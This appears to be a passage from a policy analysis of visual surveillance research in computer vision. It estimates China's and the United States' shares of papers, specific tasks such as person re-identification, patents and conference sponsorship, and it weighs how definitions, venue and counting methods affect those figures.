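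Researchers now openly present some of this work as surveillance. For example, *VESSI* (2026) covers vision-language support for surveillance and investigations, and *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) covers detecting anomalies in video. Neither title names any of CSET's six tasks, and Acharya and colleagues deliberately left out "video surveillance" and anomaly detection. A new count with the old terms could miss papers that have "surveillance" in the title.

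If a model can learn to re-identify people from pictures of other things, then under the broad definition almost any advance in general computer vision enables some surveillance. A share close to 100 percent would not distinguish one paper from another. Measuring how much a new method improves the search for people in realistic footage, whatever its stated task, would be more informative.

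## China's portion by papers, tasks, patents and sponsors

Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 36 percent of the world's visual surveillance papers in 2015 and 42 percent in 2019, according to Acharya and colleagues. Over all five years, China's share was about 40 percent. India was second with 1,596 papers, or about 11 percent.

These figures could mean that China devotes an unusual share of its research to surveillance, or only that it publishes a lot of computer vision research of every kind. In the patent study, by contrast, the United States is the largest source of the research that surveillance patents cite.

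### How much follows from China's size

China's portion of surveillance papers is the product of three numbers: its portion of all AI papers, its specialisation in computer vision within AI, and its specialisation in surveillance within computer vision. In 2019, computer vision made up 39 percent of Chinese AI research and 30 percent of the world's, a ratio of 1.3. Surveillance tasks appeared in 6 percent of Chinese computer vision papers and about 5.5 percent of the world's, a ratio of about 1.1. The brief does not give China's portion of AI research, but dividing 42 percent by the two ratios puts it at about 30 percent:

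30% × (39/30) × (6/5.5) ≈ 42%

By this estimate, China produced about 30 percent of AI papers, 38 percent of computer vision papers and 42 percent of visual surveillance papers. Most of the difference between its AI and surveillance shares arises because computer vision makes up a larger part of AI research in China than elsewhere. The surveillance ratio is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2, because the 6 percent figure is rounded and could represent anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent.

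Both ratios held roughly steady from 2015 to 2019, so the rise from 36 to 42 percent reflects the growth of Chinese AI research as a whole, not a turn towards surveillance.

In China, 6 percent of computer vision papers named a surveillance task, compared with 4 percent in the United States and the European Union and between 7 and 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Even at the American rate, China would have published roughly 1,000 surveillance papers in 2019 instead of 1,600, which would still have been about a third of the world's total.

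According to one sentence in the brief, China's output is high because "a particularly large share of Chinese computer vision research targeted surveillance tasks". This contradicts the brief's regional chart and its statement on the previous page that the Chinese proportion was not unusually high. The sentence is probably an editing error, but anyone who quotes it alone will reverse the brief's finding.

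If demand for surveillance is part of the reason Chinese researchers favour computer vision, then using that field as the baseline hides some of the demand's effect. Measured against AI as a whole, China's specialisation in surveillance is about 1.4. The preference for computer vision is strong. CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* calls the field China's primary contribution to AI, and reports that the United States leads in the most cited 1 percent of AI papers once computer vision is removed. But about 94 percent of Chinese computer vision papers name none of the six surveillance tasks, and paper counts don't show why researchers chose the field.

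Some evidence suggests that China's emphasis on computer vision and surveillance is stronger among the most influential papers. In a separate brief on high-impact AI research, CSET grouped papers into clusters by topic and identified those with a disproportionate share of each country's highly cited and top-conference work. China's clusters included general-purpose computer vision and applications of AI to surveillance and industry, while the American ones included new deep learning methods and AI ethics and safety.

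### The tasks where China stands out

China produces a disproportionate share of the research on some tasks. Chinese researchers wrote 56 percent of person re-identification papers between 2015 and 2019, and almost two-thirds of those published in 2019. That year, they also wrote nearly half of the papers on crowd analysis and on face spoofing detection. Over the five years, China published more on these three tasks than the United States and its allies and partners combined, although that group published more surveillance research overall.

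The totals in the brief also allow an estimate for the other three tasks:

| Task | World papers, 2019 | China's portion | Ratio to its portion of computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person re-identification | almost 600 | almost two-thirds | about 1.7 |
| Crowd analysis | 189 | nearly half | about 1.25 |
| Face spoofing detection | 83 | nearly half | about 1.25 |
| Face, action and emotion recognition together | about 2,800 | about 37% | just under 1 |

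The last row is the total minus the first three rows, ignoring the 2 percent of papers that name more than one task. China's portion of papers on those larger and older tasks was about the same as its portion of computer vision. Re-identification accounts for nearly all of the excess in China's portion of surveillance papers over its portion of computer vision. Without it, China's portion of visual surveillance papers in 2019 would fall from 42 to about 38 percent, the same as its portion of computer vision.

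This matters more than the modest overall ratio suggests, because re-identification is the task most directly about following people across a network of cameras. The broad search term "person detection" would explain China's high portion only if Chinese researchers used that term unusually often.

Researchers at several top Chinese institutes wrote the most cited re-identification paper of 2019. The most cited crowd counting paper that year came from one of the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close ties to China's national security apparatus. The paper listed video surveillance and public security as applications.

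### Joint American and Chinese research

The national totals overlap because some papers have authors from more than one country. Of the 1,894 surveillance papers with an American author, 525 (28 percent) also had a Chinese author. These joint papers made up 8 percent of all surveillance papers with a Chinese author. The United States and China were each other's leading foreign partners. Australia shared a larger portion of its papers with China, 219 of 496 (44 percent).

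These figures end in 2019, the year US–China collaboration peaked across 74 technologies, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The Strategist is the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which tracks research on technologies it considers critical. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but slightly more than a quarter by 2025. The article attributes this decline at least partly to government policies.

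*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) gives a more cautious account, in which the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field after 2018, largely because purely domestic output grew faster. Computer science had one of the smallest declines, which doesn't fit well with the idea that security policies drove researchers out of sensitive areas. The 28 percent figure may have fallen since 2019, but neither source isolates surveillance research, so the amount is unknown.

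### Why the patent study puts the United States first

Kalluri and colleagues found that American institutions produced more CVPR papers with downstream surveillance patents than the next several nations combined. China came second, also far ahead of the rest. The press release for the *Nature* version, available on Scimex, lists the same top two countries.

Much of the difference from the CSET ranking is due to venue, because American researchers have had a much larger share of papers at leading conferences such as CVPR than of papers overall. At 13 top AI conferences, CSET found that the American share fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 51 percent in 2019, while China's rose from 13 to 31 percent.

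The period covered also matters. The CVPR papers go back to 1990, and *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that as late as 2000 China produced less than 5 percent of the world's AI publications, against 28 percent for the United States. Kalluri and colleagues do not say whether the 2017 cut-off in their comparison over time also applies to the national totals, but papers from 2018 and 2019 would have added little to those totals because few had patents yet.

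China's share at the 13 conferences was highest in 2018 and 2019. If it rose steadily, it averaged about 20 percent from 2010 to 2017 and 30 percent in those two years. Including the later papers in full would narrow the American lead but probably not remove it, since the American share of these conferences was still above 50 percent.

The American lead also reflects volume. In 83 percent of nations with at least ten patented papers, including the United States and China, most of those papers are cited in surveillance patents. A large national total therefore mainly reflects how many CVPR papers a country publishes and how many of them are cited in patents. It is no better evidence that the United States specialises in surveillance than the 42 percent is that China does.

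### Conference sponsors

Countries can also be compared by their companies' sponsorship of conferences. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed the sponsors of the three leading computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, for 36 of the 42 editions held between 2004 and 2024. After removing universities, publishers and other sponsors that don't develop the technology, they were left with 469 companies and research institutes.

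The researchers looked for evidence of military or surveillance work on each sponsor's website, then through web searches, and finally in six public databases of military and surveillance companies. They found it for 44 percent of sponsors, with 136 having military ties and 70 having surveillance ties. About 30 percent of these sponsors did not advertise the connection themselves.

Almost half of all sponsors were American, and China came second:

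| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 228 | 64 |
| Labelled surveillance | 30 (13%) | 20 (31%) |
| Labelled military | 86 (38%) | 6 (9%) |
| Either label | 116 (51%) | 26 (41%) |

The surveillance row is unreliable evidence that Chinese companies lean towards surveillance, because each sponsor could have only one label and a company involved in both surveillance and military work counted as military. The true share involved in surveillance could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 51 percent for American sponsors and from 31 to 41 percent for Chinese ones. If about two-thirds of the military sponsors in each country also did surveillance work, the two shares would be equal.

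The United States is ahead in the combined row, which avoids this problem. But with only 64 Chinese sponsors, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. Garcia and Katirai also acknowledge that their search favoured sources in English, so they may have missed more ties among Chinese companies. Location affects the totals too, because CVPR, which accounts for most of the sponsors, nearly always takes place in the United States.

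The United States and China stand out less when sponsors with either kind of tie are counted per unit of GDP. The United States ranks third and China thirteenth. Israel ranks first, with a figure three and a half times that of South Korea, which ranks second.

Sponsorship is only loosely connected to research. A company may sponsor a conference to recruit staff, and the label describes the company's worldwide business, not the papers presented at the conference.

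### The picture since 2019

More recent figures by country cover computer vision or AI as a whole, not surveillance specifically. According to ETO, 35 percent of English-language computer vision articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author in China, compared with 13 percent for India and 11 percent for the United States. China's annual output doubled over the period, while American output grew by 25 percent.

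The 35 percent is not evidence of a decline from the 38 percent estimated for 2019. ETO credits a joint paper in full to each country. Its total also appears to include articles with no information on where the authors work, which would lower every country's percentage.

China's portion is larger among highly cited papers. In a second ETO table, which covers roughly the most cited tenth of the articles, China has 44 percent and the United States has 20 percent. Eighteen percent of American articles are in this group, compared with 13 percent of Chinese ones, but China has over twice as many there because it publishes far more.

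In December 2025, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) added computer vision to its list of technologies and rated it a high "technology monopoly risk", based on papers from 2020 to 2024. Under ASPI's *Methodology* (2024), a high rating requires the leading country to have at least three times as much high-impact research as its closest competitor and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. High-impact research means the 10 percent of papers with the most citations for their year. A medium rating requires a twofold lead and five of the top ten institutions.

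By ETO's figures, computer vision would fall just short of the high rating. China has nine of the top ten institutions for highly cited articles, but it leads the United States by only about 2.3 to 1. The counting method may explain the difference, because ASPI divides the credit for each paper among its authors. In the surveillance data, dividing credit between countries raised China's lead by about a quarter. A similar increase here would bring the ratio to about 2.9 to 1.

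The word "monopoly" overstates what the rule measures, since the papers are public and ASPI describes the rating as an indicator of possible future dominance. The 2026 update, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, covers papers from 2021 to 2025. It puts China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66, and gives 41 of them the high rating, up from 33. It does not single out computer vision.

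China's portion of surveillance papers has probably risen as well. Hung puts China's portion of all AI publications at 21 percent in 2020 and 36 percent in 2025. These figures can't be compared with the 30 percent estimated above, because Hung uses a narrower definition of AI and a database in which only about half of AI publications list an affiliation. But if China's concentration on computer vision and on surveillance had stayed the same, even a third of that growth would have raised its portion of surveillance papers above 50 percent.

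A new count might miss part of any increase, because Chinese researchers seem to have changed their wording. Wagner compared samples of computer science titles and abstracts from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. The word "surveillance" became 45 percent less frequent in papers with a Chinese affiliation, but 17 percent more frequent worldwide. Wagner suggests that researchers were describing their work in less politically sensitive terms.

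The results are preliminary, and some may have simpler explanations. For example, "facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, while "face recognition" declined by 31 percent, nearly matching the worldwide decline. Some researchers may also have changed subjects, but in a count based on titles and abstracts, a change in vocabulary could look like a change in research.

### What the paper counts leave out

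The CSET figures cover only English-language papers, so they probably understate China's portion. If Chinese researchers published one surveillance paper in Chinese for every four in English, and everyone else published only in English, China's five-year total would rise from 5,600 to 7,000 and its portion from 40 to 45 percent.

Police research seems to be a small part of what is missing. Acharya and colleagues cite an earlier CSET analysis that found 470 computer vision publications between 2010 and 2019 from China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees policing. Military branches supported most of the security forces' roughly 50,000 AI publications in that period, and the military's computer vision work appeared to focus on subjects such as remote sensing and target recognition.

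Company research is harder to assess. Five of the ten companies with the most computer vision articles in ETO's data are Chinese, including SenseTime, which is known for face recognition. Together the five have about 5,400 articles, less than 3 percent of China's total. Published research is therefore mostly academic, even though companies build many of the systems that police and shops buy.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside China, according to CSET, so a ranking by citations partly reflects the size of China's own research community.

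Each country's paper count doesn't show where the technology is used, because published methods are available to everyone. Acharya and colleagues note that companies in smaller countries such as Singapore or Israel could adapt them. They also mention concerns that openly published American research may be helping Chinese surveillance systems.
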